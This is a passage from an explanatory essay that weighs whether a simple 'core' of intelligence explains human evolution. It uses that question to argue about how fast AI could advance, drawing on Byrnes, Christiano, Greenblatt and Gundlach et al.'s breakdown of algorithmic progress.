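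On this reading, the human advance was largely a one-time gain. Yudkowsky recognises the difficulty and asks how much of the advance came from individual intelligence and how much from starting to accumulate knowledge. An AI system trained on human writing already has access to that knowledge, so it would not need to cross the same threshold.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what selection favoured could have brought a large gain. AI developers have been trying to make useful systems all along, so they should already have found most such easy gains. He therefore considered a sudden advance in human evolution weak evidence that AI will advance suddenly too.

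### Byrnes: a simple core that apes may already have

Steven Byrnes, who uses neuroscience to study AI safety, makes the most detailed recent case for a simple ingredient in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that large language models lack. He regards the cortex as a nearly uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts out random and learns from experience. The whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed that design little after the split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain design later invented farming, science and computers, which have no direct connection with the tasks it evolved for.

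Byrnes concludes that researchers could discover a similar algorithm and that it would need very little computing power. He guesses that they could train a system to human level on one gaming graphics card. He expects that once the new approach did anything impressive, it would take between zero and 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning a system far better than humans at almost everything.

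Byrnes and Deutsch propose different ingredients. If the ingredient is the algorithm of the cortex and evolution changed little after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, chimpanzees have nearly the same algorithm, and the human changes would have made it work at a larger scale, for longer or with better teachers. One reply to Byrnes goes further, suggesting that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. Much of the later evolution could have gone into growing extra blood vessels and preventing brain cancer, while an AI researcher could get the same effect by changing one number and buying more processors.

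Even if thousands of changes mattered, the key ingredient could still be simple. Most of the changes could have adjusted the brain's size, its energy supply or the timing of birth while the learning algorithm stayed the same. A short list of changes would not specifically support Byrnes's view either, because the ingredient he proposes is much older than the human lineage.

Other respondents accept that a simple core might exist but doubt that it would bring sudden progress. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, although it took many years of research to reach that point. He also expects developers to build inefficient versions of any new method first, run them on very large computers and combine them with existing models. He thinks someone would automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence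 on a gaming graphics card.

Another participant argues that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that each helped a little, because natural selection improves a design step by step and each step generally has to be useful. The genome has plenty of room for 20 such innovations. But a step can be useful for some other purpose, as feathers probably were before birds could fly. The participant allows that one innovation could still have provided most of the value.

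Byrnes replies that many parts of the brain may be necessary, but a system without them would not impress anyone. Researchers would notice the new approach only when it was nearly finished. The advance could then be sudden even if it requires many components, but a lack of visible progress beforehand can't count against his view.

### One ingredient or many in AI development

AI development provides a separate test, because researchers can remove an improvement and measure how much performance drops. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models improved through a few large innovations or many small ones. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The computation used in training grew about ten-million-fold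 over roughly the same period.

Most of the small improvements tested, such as different ways of normalising the signals inside a network, saved less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined system achieved only a 7.9-fold saving over an older type of network, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The effects of human-specific genes on progenitors seem to overlap similarly.

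Two changes did much more. One was replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, with transformers, which process many words at once. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The table combines their figures with the growth in computation, and shows the shares on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of the total |
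|---|---|---|
| More computing power | about 10,000,000 | 62% |
| Transformers in place of LSTMs | 352 | 22% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 5% |
| Other improvements they could account for | 2.6 | 4% |
| Rest of the 22,000-fold estimate | 6.5 | 7% |

By this count, one architectural idea produced more than half of the algorithmic gain, but increased computing power contributed far more than any idea. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million adjustable weights, far smaller than modern language models. The 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, which would leave nothing in the last row. Better training data has no row because estimates of its effect are too uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the usual measure of "algorithmic progress" includes better data as well as better algorithms.

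The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of models trained in 2017. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. A design could help a small brain only a little and a big brain a lot, so a small difference in performance between small-brained animals would not show that they lack the key design.

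It also means that steady progress is weak evidence that there were many innovations. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a few discoveries whose benefits increase with scale could produce much of this trend, even though its regularity suggests a long series of small ones. Similarly, brain growth over two or three million years could have kept increasing the benefit of a few old changes.

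Since 2023, reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, have contributed to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by these models. Developers build them by further training existing language models, so deliberate reasoning did not require a new architecture. This gives some support to the Astral Codex Ten contributor who expected such reasoning to be a different use of existing abilities.

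Researchers still disagree about whether another ingredient is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, but also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, who does not expect scaling language models to produce human-level AI. The human–chimpanzee comparison cannot settle this dispute, because language models don't have an ape's brain or childhood, and they learn from far more text than any person could read.
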